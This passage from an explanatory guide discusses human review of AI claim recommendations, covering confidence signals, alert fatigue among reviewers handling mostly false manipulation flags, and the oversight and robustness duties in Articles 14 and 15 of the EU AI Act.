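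The trial didn't test the accuracy figure and the traffic light separately, so either could account for the gain. The errors were also inserted deliberately, so there was no particular reason for the other models to make them too. On real cases, models often make the same mistake, and the traffic light could then be green beside a wrong recommendation.

### Keeping attention when most flags are false

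Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to warnings after many of them turn out to be false. It is a particular risk with manipulation flags because the insurer's check produces about 83 false ones for every true one. A reviewer who handles 50 of these flags a day would see a manipulated claim about once every two working days, and might already be dismissing flags out of habit when one appears.

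Long runs of sound recommendations might make reviewers more trusting. Fan and colleagues' experiment gives some indirect support for this concern, though it didn't test flags. Participants' trust gradually fell when they repeatedly detected misleading explanations and recovered after a run of honest ones.

Sending more claims to review can therefore catch fewer errors. Suppose 250 flagged claims contain 40 errors, and tired reviewers catch half of them, or 20. If reviewers instead check only the 150 most suspicious claims, which contain 30 of those errors, and catch 80% because the queue is shorter, they find 24. The insurer can test whether its reviewers tire by adding claims with known errors to the queue and comparing results at different times of day. If reviewers catch 24 of 30 test errors in the morning but 15 of 30 in the late afternoon, the queue is probably too long. The software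 must stop test claims from leading to real payments.

One person can also screen the flags before they reach the decision-maker, as in the Pittsburgh intensive-care trial. This protects the treating doctors' attention, but the screener still sees every false alert, so the hospital should test the screener's performance too.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. Article 14 requires that these systems be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or override its output. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and resistance to outsiders who try to alter the system's output, including by poisoning its training data or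 crafting inputs to mislead it.

The Act originally required these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, so an organisation should check which date now applies to its system.
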